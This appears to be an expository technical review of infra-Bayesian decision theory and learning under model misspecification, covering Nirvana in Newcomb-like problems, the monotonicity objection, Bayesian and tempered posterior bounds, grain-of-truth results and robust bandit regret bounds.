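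An ordinary environment responds only to actions the agent has taken, not to its policy. To represent Newcomb's problem with a set of ordinary environments, the original posts build one for each possible prediction. These environments alone are not enough, because the maximin rule would recommend taking both boxes, which guarantees $1. Taking one box guarantees only $0, the payoff in the environment where Omega predicted that the agent would take both.

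The posts therefore add an observation called Nirvana, which ends the history with an infinite reward. The agent reaches Nirvana whenever it acts against the prediction built into the environment. Since the maximin rule uses the environment with the lowest value, it never uses one that leads to Nirvana.

| Policy | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, without Nirvana | $100 | $0 | $0 |
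| Both boxes, without Nirvana | $101 | $1 | $1 |
| One box, with Nirvana | $100 | Infinite | $100 |
| Both boxes, with Nirvana | Infinite | $1 | $1 |

The device fails if a wrong prediction can prevent the agent from ever contradicting it. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1 on seeing the large box full. The agent would in fact leave the $1 in that case, but would take both boxes if the large one were empty. In the environment where Omega predicted that the agent would always take both, the large box is empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1. It never contradicts the prediction, so it doesn't reach Nirvana. Its policy therefore guarantees only $1, the same as always taking both.

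If Omega sometimes makes mistakes, the agent will occasionally see a full box despite the wrong prediction, leave the $1, and reach Nirvana. Any chance of this is enough to make the two policies' guarantees differ if the reward is infinite, but it may not be if the reward is finite. If Omega errs 1 per cent of the time and Nirvana is worth only $101, the top prize, both policies again guarantee 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.

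*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls laws "pseudocausal" if one can translate them into sets of ordinary environments by adding Nirvana, and uses "acausal" for the wider class that includes the transparent problem with a perfect predictor. An agent can handle that problem either by using the law directly or by counting Nirvana as possible even where its probability is infinitesimal. Either way, the agent matches updateless decision theory, in which an agent adopts the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. Throughout, changes to the policy in the very distant future must have only a small effect on the present. For example, Omega can fill a box because it expects the agent to take one box in each of the next hundred rounds, but not because it expects the agent to do so forever.

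The usual complaint about Nirvana is that it builds in the answer, because whoever writes down the problem marks certain combinations as infinitely good so that the maximin rule will ignore them, instead of simply ruling them out. Kosoy agrees that Nirvana is unnecessary, and has since described a version in which the contradictory branches receive no probability. But Kosoy thinks the complaint misses the purpose of the example, which concerns learning. According to Kosoy, a classical reinforcement learner reaches the best reward in the original repeated Newcomb game but not in some similar games, while an ideal infra-Bayesian learner reaches it in all the pseudocausal ones.

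This is a better test than a single choice, because the learner isn't told which problem it faces. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its tour of decision problems "cheating, in a sense", since it assumes that the agent starts with the right hypothesis. Kosoy now leans towards thinking that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed on the acausal problems. To succeed, an agent would have to keep following a hypothesis after seeing something that the hypothesis ruled out, and a learner ought to discard such a hypothesis.

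### The monotonicity objection

David Matolcsi, a mathematician by training, spent over three months studying the theory under Kosoy's mentorship and published a largely critical assessment in 2023. He thought it handled Newcomb-like problems well and made some progress on unrealizable environments, but found many definitions and very few proven advantages over older models of an ideal agent. It also offered no solution to traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm before the agent can learn to avoid them. Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to any ideal agent for the theory to help. Kosoy regards the ideal as a target for algorithms to approximate. Researchers have since proved regret bounds for some classes of laws and implemented a small version.

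Matolcsi's most specific objection is about what such an agent could value. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory published in 2021, describes the universe from the outside, including which computations run in it. It implies a monotonicity principle, which requires the agent to act as though no event had negative value. Matolcsi (2023), in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, argues that this problem also arises in infra-Bayesianism without physicalism.

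The argument depends on one moral assumption, that harm grows less than in proportion to the number of identical copies of a victim. Many people think, for example, that running exactly the same simulation of a person's suffering twice is less than twice as bad as running it once. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent is offered a deal in which it creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it acts as if the unseen parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain enormous numbers of copies of this person suffering in exactly this way. If harm grows with the square root of the number of copies and there are already a trillion, one more adds only about half a millionth of the harm of the first. The worst case contains no hidden copies of the child enjoying the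 ice cream, so that benefit counts in full. With enough hidden copies of the victim, the agent accepts the deal.

In the discussion of Matolcsi's post, Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Physicalism assumes this because doing so gives hypotheses convenient mathematical properties when the agent refines its picture of the world. Kosoy conjectures that these properties matter for learning but does not know whether they are necessary. Matolcsi notes that one could also avoid the conclusion by counting every copy in full, though physicalism relies heavily on the opposite assumption.

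Another participant in the discussion proposed setting zero at the utility of a thoroughly randomized environment and changing the decision rule so that the imagined opponent pushes outcomes towards zero instead of towards the worst possible state. Pessimism is a sensible precaution in most familiar settings, where random damage makes things worse, but random damage to a minefield or a torture chamber would probably improve it. Nobody in the discussion worked out how the change would affect the theorems. The definition of an infradistribution depends on the opponent's choice being a minimum, which it would no longer be.

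Kosoy's reply is correct for the basic theory, where utility depends on the agent's own history of actions and observations, so copies that it never observes cannot affect its choices. The objection applies once the agent cares about events it will never see, as an agent concerned with other people's welfare presumably would. Its designers would then need laws that limit what the unobserved parts of the world can contain, even though laws were supposed to let the agent leave those parts unspecified.

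## What averaging over a prior guarantees a learner

A Bayesian mixture never predicts much worse than the best of its hypotheses, even if all of them are false. An agent that uses the mixture to choose actions has weaker guarantees, and most of them require one of the hypotheses to be true.

### The price of not knowing the best hypothesis

Log loss is a common measure of a forecaster's accuracy. If the forecaster gave probability q to the actual outcome, its loss for that round is −ln q, measured in nats. A 90 per cent forecast has a loss of 0.11 nats if it turns out right and 2.30 if it turns out wrong. For a 50 per cent forecast, the loss is 0.69 either way.

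The probabilities of successive observations multiply, so a forecaster's losses add up to −ln of the probability it gave to the whole series at the start. The mixture's probability for a series x, m(x), is the weighted sum of its hypotheses' probabilities. No term in this sum is negative, so m(x) ≥ w_k p_k(x) for every hypothesis k. Taking logarithms gives

−ln m(x) ≤ −ln p_k(x) + ln(1/w_k).

The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of hypothesis k by at most ln(1/w_k). With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, this bound is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats for the whole series. Over 10,000 rounds, that averages less than a thousandth of a nat per round. Adding another thousand hypotheses, again with equal weights, would raise the bound by 0.69 nats.

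The inequality holds for every data series, including one that an opponent picks after studying the prior, because its derivation makes no assumptions about where the data come from. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the same inequality to an infinite list of hypotheses, giving each a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. The excess loss is then at most 0.69 nats per bit of that description.

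The bound also implies that the mixture's forecasts become accurate if hypothesis k is true. In that case, the expected excess loss in each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's, which is never negative. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the expected divergences add up to at most 6.9 nats, however many rounds there are. On average, the divergence therefore exceeds 0.01 nats in at most about 690 rounds.

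In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result, known as merging of opinions, which covers forecasts of the entire future and not just the next round. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the prior has a grain of truth, meaning it gives the true hypothesis a positive weight, however small. Two Bayesians with different priors will therefore come to agree if both priors meet this condition.

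The theorem requires the mixture to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality. A uniform prior over a coin's bias does not meet this condition. If the coin is fair, its long-run frequency of heads is certain to be one half, but the uniform prior gives that exact frequency zero probability. The forecast for the next toss still converges to 50 per cent, but the agent never comes to expect a long-run frequency of exactly one half.

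Merging also applies only to predictions of what happens under the agent's own policy. Someone who always eats at the same restaurant will learn what to expect there, but may stay wrong about the one next door.

### Learning to act

To learn which actions are best, an agent may have to try some that turn out badly. A class of environments is learnable if there are policies whose regret approaches zero in every environment of the class as the agent becomes more patient, giving more weight to the distant future. Total reward is scaled so that earning 1 in every round gives a total of 1. A patient agent can therefore explore for many rounds and lose little total reward.

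According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable learnable class, provided the prior gives every environment in it a positive weight. A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected reward under the mixture, which is equivalent to minimizing the average regret w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …, where R_k is the regret in environment k. If the class is learnable, some policies bring this average towards zero, and the Bayes-optimal ones must do at least as well. The benchmark in each environment is the best policy for it, so no regret is negative, and

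R_k ≤ (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …)/w_k.

As patience increases, the right-hand side shrinks to zero for every k. At any given level of patience, however, the bound may be too weak to be useful. With 1,000 equally weighted environments, an average regret of 0.0005 allows a regret of 0.5 in one of them. A small weight weakens the bound much more here than in prediction, because the bound grows with 1/w_k instead of its logarithm.

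The result covers bandits, in which each observation depends only on the latest action and an agent can try every action repeatedly. It also covers environments with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other. In both cases, a patient agent can recover from early mistakes.

Classes that allow irreversible mistakes may not be learnable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back. Under the first hypothesis, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the right door leads to nothing. Under the second, the doors are swapped. If the agent goes left with probability q, its regret is 1 − q under the first hypothesis and q under the second, so its regret is at least 1/2 under one of them, however patient it is.

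A Bayesian agent that gives the left door a 60 per cent chance of being the good one goes left. This is the best choice on average, but if it is wrong, the agent finds out too late to go back. Its forecasts are then perfect, as merging of opinions guarantees, but they can't help it. According to *Performance guarantees*, neither classical learning theory nor infra-Bayesianism has a good account of such traps.

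### A coin that neither hypothesis describes

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.1 or 0.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to a hypothesis with chance h is

½ ln(0.5/h) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − h)),

which is 0.51 nats for 0.1 and 0.22 nats for 0.8. The second hypothesis therefore gains an average of 0.29 nats of evidence per toss. With equal starting weights, the odds in its favour after 50 heads in 100 tosses are about 3 trillion to one.

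As in Marinacci and Massari's urn, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, which here is 0.8. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) credits the general result to several papers, the earliest by Robert Berk in 1966.

Suppose someone offers the agent a bet before every toss that costs 70 cents and pays $1 on heads. Once the agent is nearly certain that the chance of heads is 0.8, it buys every bet and expects to gain 10 cents each time. In fact it loses an average of 20 cents a round, and further evidence will not make it stop.

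| Forecaster | Total log loss after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses | Result of the bets it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads 0.1 | 1,204.0 | $0 |
| Chance of heads 0.8 | 916.3 | −$200 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 917.0 | About −$200 |
| True chance, 0.5 | 693.1 | $0 |

The log-loss bound holds throughout. The mixture's loss is 0.69 nats above that of the 0.8 hypothesis, exactly the bound's maximum of ln 2. But the bound only compares the mixture with its own hypotheses, and the best of them loses 0.22 nats more per round than the true distribution.

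The bound is also on log loss, which is the wrong measure for a bettor. An agent who was sure of 0.1 would have much worse log loss but would refuse every bet and lose nothing. The mixture therefore does much worse at betting than the best bettor in it, even though its log loss is close to that of the best forecaster.

A learner can instead weight hypotheses by the money they would have lost. Jewson reviews this kind of generalized Bayesian updating, which multiplies each starting weight by e^(−loss) for a loss function that suits the task. In the example, the weight would move to 0.1 and the agent would stop buying. But the new weights describe only how useful the hypotheses were for these bets. If the seller switched to offering bets on tails for 70 cents, an agent relying on 0.1 would buy them all and again lose 20 cents a round. Measuring the loss in cents instead of dollars would also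 make the agent learn a hundred times as fast.

An agent can have low regret in every environment in a class and still behave badly outside it. *Performance guarantees* gives another example of this, in which an agent considers only bandits and one of its two actions is always better than the other. The agent takes the worse action while its observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. In any bandit, the pattern breaks so quickly that the agent takes the worse action only about twice on average. But in an environment whose observations always alternate, it takes the worse action for ever.

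A Bayes-optimal agent can also go wrong. Suppose it gives up a little reward each round to take an action that it thinks might influence later rewards. A message in Morse code then appears in its observations, promising a long run of high rewards if the agent continues until a certain date. The date passes without the high rewards, and a new message promises them at a later date. If the prior gives enough weight to each hypothesis on which a particular promise is true, and very little to other explanations of the messages, the agent keeps taking the action for a substantial part of its effective lifetime. None of these hypotheses involves a trap, and the class is learnable. The agent fails because the class does not include an environment in which every promise is false. The prior in this example is contrived, but the usual theorems do not rule it out.

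### When the posterior misses the best model

In the coin example, the posterior at least concentrated on the closest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found that the posterior can fail to do even that over long stretches of data in an ordinary regression problem. A shorter, revised version of the paper appeared in a journal in 2017.

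One experiment fitted curves to points on a graph. Each model was a polynomial of degree up to 50, with noise of the same size everywhere. In reality, a fair coin decided how each point was generated. After heads, its horizontal position was anywhere between −1 and 1, and its height was pure noise around zero. After tails, the point was exactly at (0, 0). The closest model in Kullback–Leibler divergence was a flat line at height zero, which also gave the correct average height everywhere. With 100 points, the Bayesian average was instead a curve that followed the noise.

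In their main experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen used up to 50 inputs, of which only four mattered. Over the first 100 observations, the average squared error of Bayesian averaging was about three times that of the best model. Bayesian averaging eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number of inputs. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that this happens in a more artificial classification problem. When the noise really was the same everywhere, the extra inputs did no harm.

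The exact points at zero cause the problem, although they look like easy cases. Several wiggly curves can agree near zero and differ elsewhere, so their mixture makes precise predictions near zero and vague ones elsewhere. This matches the true pattern of noise better than any single model can. The mixture therefore has a low log loss, as the bound requires, and can even have a lower one than the best single model. But its average curve is poor. Lower log loss means lower squared error for a single model with a given noise level, but not necessarily for a mixture.

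Misspecification can also slow learning in simpler problems. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a coin with a true chance of heads of 0.6 and a learner who considers only 0.2 and 0.8. After 50 tosses, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the evidence fails to favour 0.8, the better hypothesis. If the true chance were 0.8, the probability of this would be less than one in ten thousand. When there are many bad hypotheses, the evidence is much more likely to favour at least one of them over the best hypothesis.

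### What a lower learning rate can repair

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make the learner trust the data less. A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, so the weight of hypothesis k becomes proportional to

w_k p_k(x)^η.

When η is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. When η is 1/2, a hundred observations count as fifty, and when η is 0, the learner keeps its prior whatever it observes.

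Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it adds up the log loss the learner would expect in each round from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior, then picks the value with the lowest total. This penalizes a posterior that predicts well only because it mixes very different hypotheses. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted far better than ordinary Bayesian averaging. Choosing η by the mixture's log loss did not work, because that criterion favoured values close to 1.

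A lower learning rate does not help the bettor with the misspecified coin. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, setting η = 0.4 reduces the odds in favour of 0.8 from 3 trillion to one to about 100,000 to one, and the bettor still buys the bets. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that this is general, because if the tempered and ordinary posteriors both converge, they converge on the same hypotheses. The learning rate can affect how fast they converge, and a rate below 1 can help when the conditions for convergence fail at 1.

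In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about forecasts. Tempering can help in small samples, but once the posterior has concentrated, all learning rates within a fixed positive range give nearly the same predictions. Tempering also doesn't restore calibration, meaning that events forecast at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. These results don't contradict Grünwald and van Ommen, whose posterior had not concentrated at the sample sizes where tempering helped most.

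Tempering is more clearly useful for correcting overconfidence about a model's parameters. As Jewson explains, a misspecified model can give an interval of the wrong width around even the best available estimate, and a rate below 1 widens that interval. But one rate cannot in general give the right width for every parameter.

Choosing the rate is difficult in practice. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression whose model left out a relevant variable. SafeBayes produced rates that approached a constant as the sample grew, but a Bayesian form of cross-validation produced rates that fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. They also proved that the prior's effect on the average estimate becomes negligible compared with sampling error only if the rate stays well above 1/√n. For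 10,000 observations, 1/√n is 0.01, and a rate of 0.01 gives the data the weight of only 100 observations.

Another proposal is to simulate data from the tempered posterior and choose the learning rate that makes the simulated data look most like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard Gaussian linear model. A lower rate is a useful precaution against learning too fast when the model may be wrong, but it cannot add a hypothesis that the model lacks.

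### Agents that model one another

Misspecification is especially hard to avoid when the environment includes other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play the same game every day. Each has a prior over the other's strategies and plays a best reply to the resulting mixture. Alice's learning problem is realizable only if Bob's strategy is among her hypotheses, but Bob's strategy depends on his beliefs about hers. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that such players approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each prior gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to mixtures over the class.

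Some small classes have this property. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until day t, or until someone defects, and then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. Whatever weights a player puts on these strategies, a best reply has the same form. But the class omits strategies that forgive a defection, so the player's prior is again misspecified if the opponent uses one.

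If a player considers every strategy that a computer program can carry out, the resulting mixture is too complicated for any program to compute exactly, so the player's own best reply may lie outside the class. Adding more powerful strategies to the class also enlarges the mixture, and the best reply may again lie outside it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, note that whenever a low-regret strategy lies outside the class it was designed for, at least one of the players has to learn without realizability.

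Self-reference is another obstacle, because a program that could predict its own output could also do the opposite. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that avoids this contradiction. It answers whether a program's chance of producing a given output is above some threshold, even if the program itself queries the oracle, and it may answer at random when the chance is exactly at the threshold. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it has more than a 50 per cent chance of printing 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is exactly at the threshold, so the random answer is consistent.

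*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used such oracles to construct a class of environments that can contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues say that this work did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and offer a solution that does. Their class contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class.

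Wyeth and colleagues' Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium in a known, repeated game. When the players don't know the game, the result applies to Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) pursues a related idea with an oracle that answers questions about the Bayesian mixture, so that an agent's hypotheses can include universes containing agents like itself.

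Despite this progress, Kosoy and Pathak call the problem open. The disagreement seems to be about what counts as a solution. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a suitable class exists and that a program can approximate its strategies by successive guesses that eventually settle. But such a program cannot in general compute how close its current guess is, and all the players have to rely on the same oracle. The result answers the logical question of whether Bayesians can consistently include one another in their priors, but it does not provide a learner that runs in a reasonable time, which is what Kosoy and Pathak want. Their own approach uses set-valued hypotheses.

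### Learning part of a pattern

Reflective oracles also let a mixture learn a rule that covers only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. No computable hypothesis describes the whole sequence, but a person would soon notice the repeats. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that the usual form of Solomonoff induction, which weights all computable hypotheses by their simplicity, can fail to learn this rule. A version that rescales the forecasts to add up to 1 does learn it.

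Kusum proves a similar result for mixtures built with a reflective oracle. Consider a hypothesis h that is certain of the repeat at every even position and copies the mixture's forecast at every odd one. The two have the same loss at odd positions, so those losses cancel in the log-loss bound. At even positions h loses nothing, so the mixture's total loss there is at most ln(1/w_h), where w_h is the weight of h. If that weight is 2^(−20), the bound is 13.9 nats. The mixture loses at least 0.69 nats each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at no more than 20 even positions, however long the sequence is. The argument requires the mixture to include h, and the oracle makes this possible even though h is defined in terms of the mixture.

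Kusum extends the result to models that only place bounds on the chance of the next bit. If the bounds are computable, the mixture's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1, whatever process within the bounds produces the data. So in principle, a Bayesian mixture can learn the kind of partial description that an infra-Bayesian law provides. But a forecast inside the range can still be a poor basis for a bet. If the chance of heads may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, a forecast of 0.75 is allowed, and an agent that relies on it will pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, even though heads may come up only a fifth of the time.

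## What learning with sets of distributions guarantees

A learner that uses sets of distributions can have a true hypothesis about an environment it cannot describe exactly. For the fair coin on which a misspecified Bayesian lost 20 cents a round, suppose the learner's hypothesis is that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.8 on every toss and may change from toss to toss. This hypothesis is true, though it leaves most of the coin's behaviour open. Under it, a bet that costs 70 cents and pays $1 on heads has a lower expectation of −30 cents, so the learner refuses the bet every round and loses nothing.

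This learner had nothing to learn, because it started with a single hypothesis that happened to be true. A useful guarantee has to cover a learner that starts with many set-valued hypotheses and must learn which to rely on while its choices cost money.

### Robust bandits

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions, called arms. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution over outcomes. In a robust bandit, each arm has a credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it each round. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced robust bandits under their earlier name, imprecise bandits.

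The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward r(x, y) for each arm x and outcome y, and a class H of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h gives every arm x a credal set h(x). The adversary secretly picks one hypothesis h* from H as the true one. Every round t then goes as follows:

1. The learner picks an arm xₜ.
2. The adversary, who can see this arm and the whole history, picks a distribution from h*(xₜ).
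3. The learner sees an outcome yₜ drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner receives the reward r(xₜ, yₜ).

The adversary need not be a real opponent. It stands for everything about the environment that the true hypothesis leaves open.

Under a hypothesis h, each arm has a guaranteed expected reward, and the best of these guarantees is the hypothesis's value:

L(h, x) = min E_p[r(x, y)] over all p in h(x)

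V(h) = max L(h, x) over all arms x

Maximin regret over T rounds compares the learner's expected total reward with this value:

R_T = T × V(h*) − E[r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x_T, y_T)].

A regret bound limits R_T for every hypothesis in H and every adversary that obeys that hypothesis. The adversary sees the chosen arm before responding, so randomizing within a round doesn't protect the learner. If the real environment's response cannot depend on the learner's random choice, the modeller can treat each mixture of actions as a separate arm, as Kosoy does for repeated two-player games.

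When there are only a few arms, a learner can keep maximin regret low without using the hypotheses. Exp3, an older algorithm for adversarial bandits, earns nearly as much as the best single arm would have against the same adversary. The maximin arm would have had an expected reward of at least V(h*) in every round, so the best single arm at least matches the maximin benchmark. With K arms and T rounds, the regret is at most about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this bound is about 316 for 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round. For a million arms and the same number of rounds, it is 100,000, which is ten times the total reward available. The hypotheses become useful when there are very many or infinitely many arms.

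### A regret bound for a linear class

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every morning. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another runs from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected number of leisure trips a day is fixed, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The expected volume of traffic on the crossing road is also fixed. A hypothesis specifies these two expected volumes and leaves the split open.

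The reward is minus the total time drivers spend at red lights. If the two junctions had different settings, all the leisure traffic might take the road with the longer wait, so using the same settings at both gives the best guarantee. How much green time to give the crossing road depends on the two unknown volumes, which the learner has to discover.

The usual bandit models don't fit this problem. The standard version requires a fixed distribution, which the split doesn't have. The learner also has infinitely many arms and cannot assume that similar settings give similar results, because drivers may change their habits abruptly when a red light exceeds some length. Kosoy's theorem requires regularity only in how the credal sets depend on the arm.

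The theorem covers hypotheses that restrict the expected outcome through linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on the unknown parameters. The learner follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. Among the hypotheses that are still plausible, it finds the one with the highest value and repeatedly plays that hypothesis's best arm. While the true hypothesis remains plausible, this highest value is at least the true hypothesis's value, so the regret is small if the arm yields what the optimistic hypothesis guarantees. Otherwise, the average outcome contradicts the optimistic hypothesis, and the learner can discard it along with many others.

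With high probability the true hypothesis survives, and the regret grows no faster than

(R/s) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T,

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with T. Here Z is the number of dimensions of the parameter space and W the number of equations. The number s is the sine of the angle at which a hypothesis's equations cut the edge of the outcome set, so it is close to 0 when they barely touch it. R measures how badly scaled the equations are. Kosoy proves that any bound of this form must depend on both R and s.

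Regret grows only with the logarithm of T if every misleading hypothesis differs enough from the true one. A false hypothesis is misleading if its value is at least as high as the true one's and its best arm is not a best arm under the truth. It differs enough if the expected outcomes it allows for that arm are all at least some fixed distance g from those the true hypothesis allows. The regret bound is proportional to 1/g, but its dependence on the number of parameters worsens from Z² to Z⁴.

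The coin hypothesis falls outside the linear class because "between 0.4 and 0.8" is a pair of inequalities. With only two outcomes, a linear equation can only fix the chance of heads or leave it entirely open. Kosoy gives a reason for excluding inequalities in general. In one family of problems with D-dimensional arms, where each hypothesis is a single inequality, every learner's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21 that is T^0.9, which is hardly better than not learning. This problem doesn't affect the coin bets, where the learner has only two acts.

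### Earning or learning

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy dropped the restriction to linear equations. They adapted the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses that give each arm a single distribution. A good choice should either earn close to the best possible reward or help the learner tell its hypotheses apart, so the coefficient measures how much reward the learner may have to give up in a round that teaches it little.

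To apply this to sets, Appel and Kosoy first had to decide when a hypothesis fits an estimate. If an observer estimates the chance of heads at 0.5, the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.8" fits perfectly, because it allows 0.5. They therefore use an asymmetric distance from a set A to a set B:

D(A → B) = max over p in A of (min over q in B of D(p, q)).

This is zero whenever A lies inside B. The distance D(p, q) between two distributions is the Hellinger distance, whose square is 1 − Σ √(p(ω)q(ω)). The distance from the estimate of 0.5 to the hypothesis "between 0.4 and 0.8" is 0. The distance in the other direction is about 0.23, because the hypothesis also allows 0.8. Only the first direction matters to the learner, since tosses with a chance of 0.5 can never refute a hypothesis that allows that chance.

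The coefficient for an estimate m, which gives one distribution for each arm, is

c(ε) = min over p of (max over μ of E[V(h) − L(m, x)]), where E[D²(m(x) → h(x))] ≤ ε².

The learner chooses p, a distribution over arms. The maximum is over μ, which gives hypotheses weights that sum to at most 1, and both expectations use these weights and p. Since m gives each arm a single distribution, L(m, x) is the expected reward under the estimate. The condition limits how far the weighted hypotheses may be from the estimate.

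Suppose one hypothesis puts the coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.8, and a second puts it between 0.75 and 0.9. The learner sees every toss whether it bets or not, and its current estimate is 0.5. Under the second hypothesis, a 70-cent bet has an expected gain of at least 5 cents. The squared distance between that hypothesis and the estimate is 0.034, so if ε² is 0.001, the hypothesis can have a weight of at most 0.001/0.034, or about 0.03. A learner that refuses the bet therefore falls short by at most 0.03 × 5 cents, or about 0.15 cents. A learner that takes the bet expects to lose 20 cents, and falls short by that amount against the first hypothesis. Refusing is best, and the coefficient for this estimate is about 0.15 cents.

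Appel and Kosoy started from a 2023 version of the coefficient by Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han, in which a hypothesis counted either in full or not at all. They could not use it to bound the regret for hypotheses beyond the cutoff when working with sets of distributions. If hypotheses are weighted instead, one at twice the permitted squared distance still counts for half.

In each round, the learner updates its estimate, finds the distribution p that achieves the minimum, and draws an arm from p. It sets ε² = β/T, where β is an upper limit on the estimates' total squared distance from the true hypothesis. Its regret is then at most 2T times the largest coefficient for any estimate, plus the total amount by which the estimates overstate the rewards, plus a small term for the chance that the estimates fail.

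### A prediction market that produces the estimates

A Bayesian would produce the estimates by weighting hypotheses by how probable they made the data. A set-valued hypothesis gives the data a range of probabilities, so Appel and Kosoy used a simulated prediction market instead. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some starting wealth. In every round, the algorithm sets the market odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Those odds are the learner's estimate.

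A bettor bets only when the market's probability lies outside its credal set. Suppose the market gives heads a probability of 0.9, and a bettor's credal set contains the probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8. The nearest probability in the set is 0.8, so the bettor bets on tails. By Appel and Kosoy's formula, its wealth falls by 4.7 per cent after heads and rises by 42.4 per cent after tails. If the true probability of heads were 0.9, these changes would cancel on average. If the coin is fair, the bettor's wealth grows by an average of about 19 per cent a round at this market probability. The bettor stops betting when the market's probability falls to 0.8.

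If a hypothesis is true and the market stays far from it, the hypothesis's bettor keeps making money on average. But it can never own more than the total, so the market cannot stay wrong for long. With |H| hypotheses, each bettor starts with a share of about 1/(2|H|). With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the total expected squared distance from the estimates to any true hypothesis is at most

ln(2|H|/δ).

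For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 1 per cent, the bound is 12.2 for any number of rounds. The log-loss bound for a Bayesian mixture with 1,000 equal weights was 6.9 nats. The two bounds measure different things, but both grow only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so the learner can include many hypotheses without raising either bound much.

The other half of the starting wealth belongs almost entirely to a pessimist, who bets that the market is overstating the rewards. Appel and Kosoy explain why the pessimist is needed with the example of an arm that always pays 0.8, when the true hypothesis is that it pays at least 0.7. A market that always predicts 0.9 is perfectly accurate by the asymmetric distance, because 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis. But a learner that relies on the market could keep choosing this arm over one that pays 0.85. The pessimist's profits push the estimate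 down. With δ = 1 per cent, the total overstatement after 10,000 rounds is at most about 470, or 0.047 a round.

### From the coefficient to regret

For the linear class, Appel and Kosoy's method reduces the regret bound's dependence on the number of parameters, Z, from Z² to Z, so with ten parameters the bound is about ten times smaller. The regret still grows as √T. The linear dependence on dimension matches the known result for ordinary linear bandits.

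The method also applies to robust Markov decision processes that run in episodes. Each episode counts as one round, and choosing a policy for the episode counts as choosing an arm. If an episode has H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes grows as

H√(S³AT).

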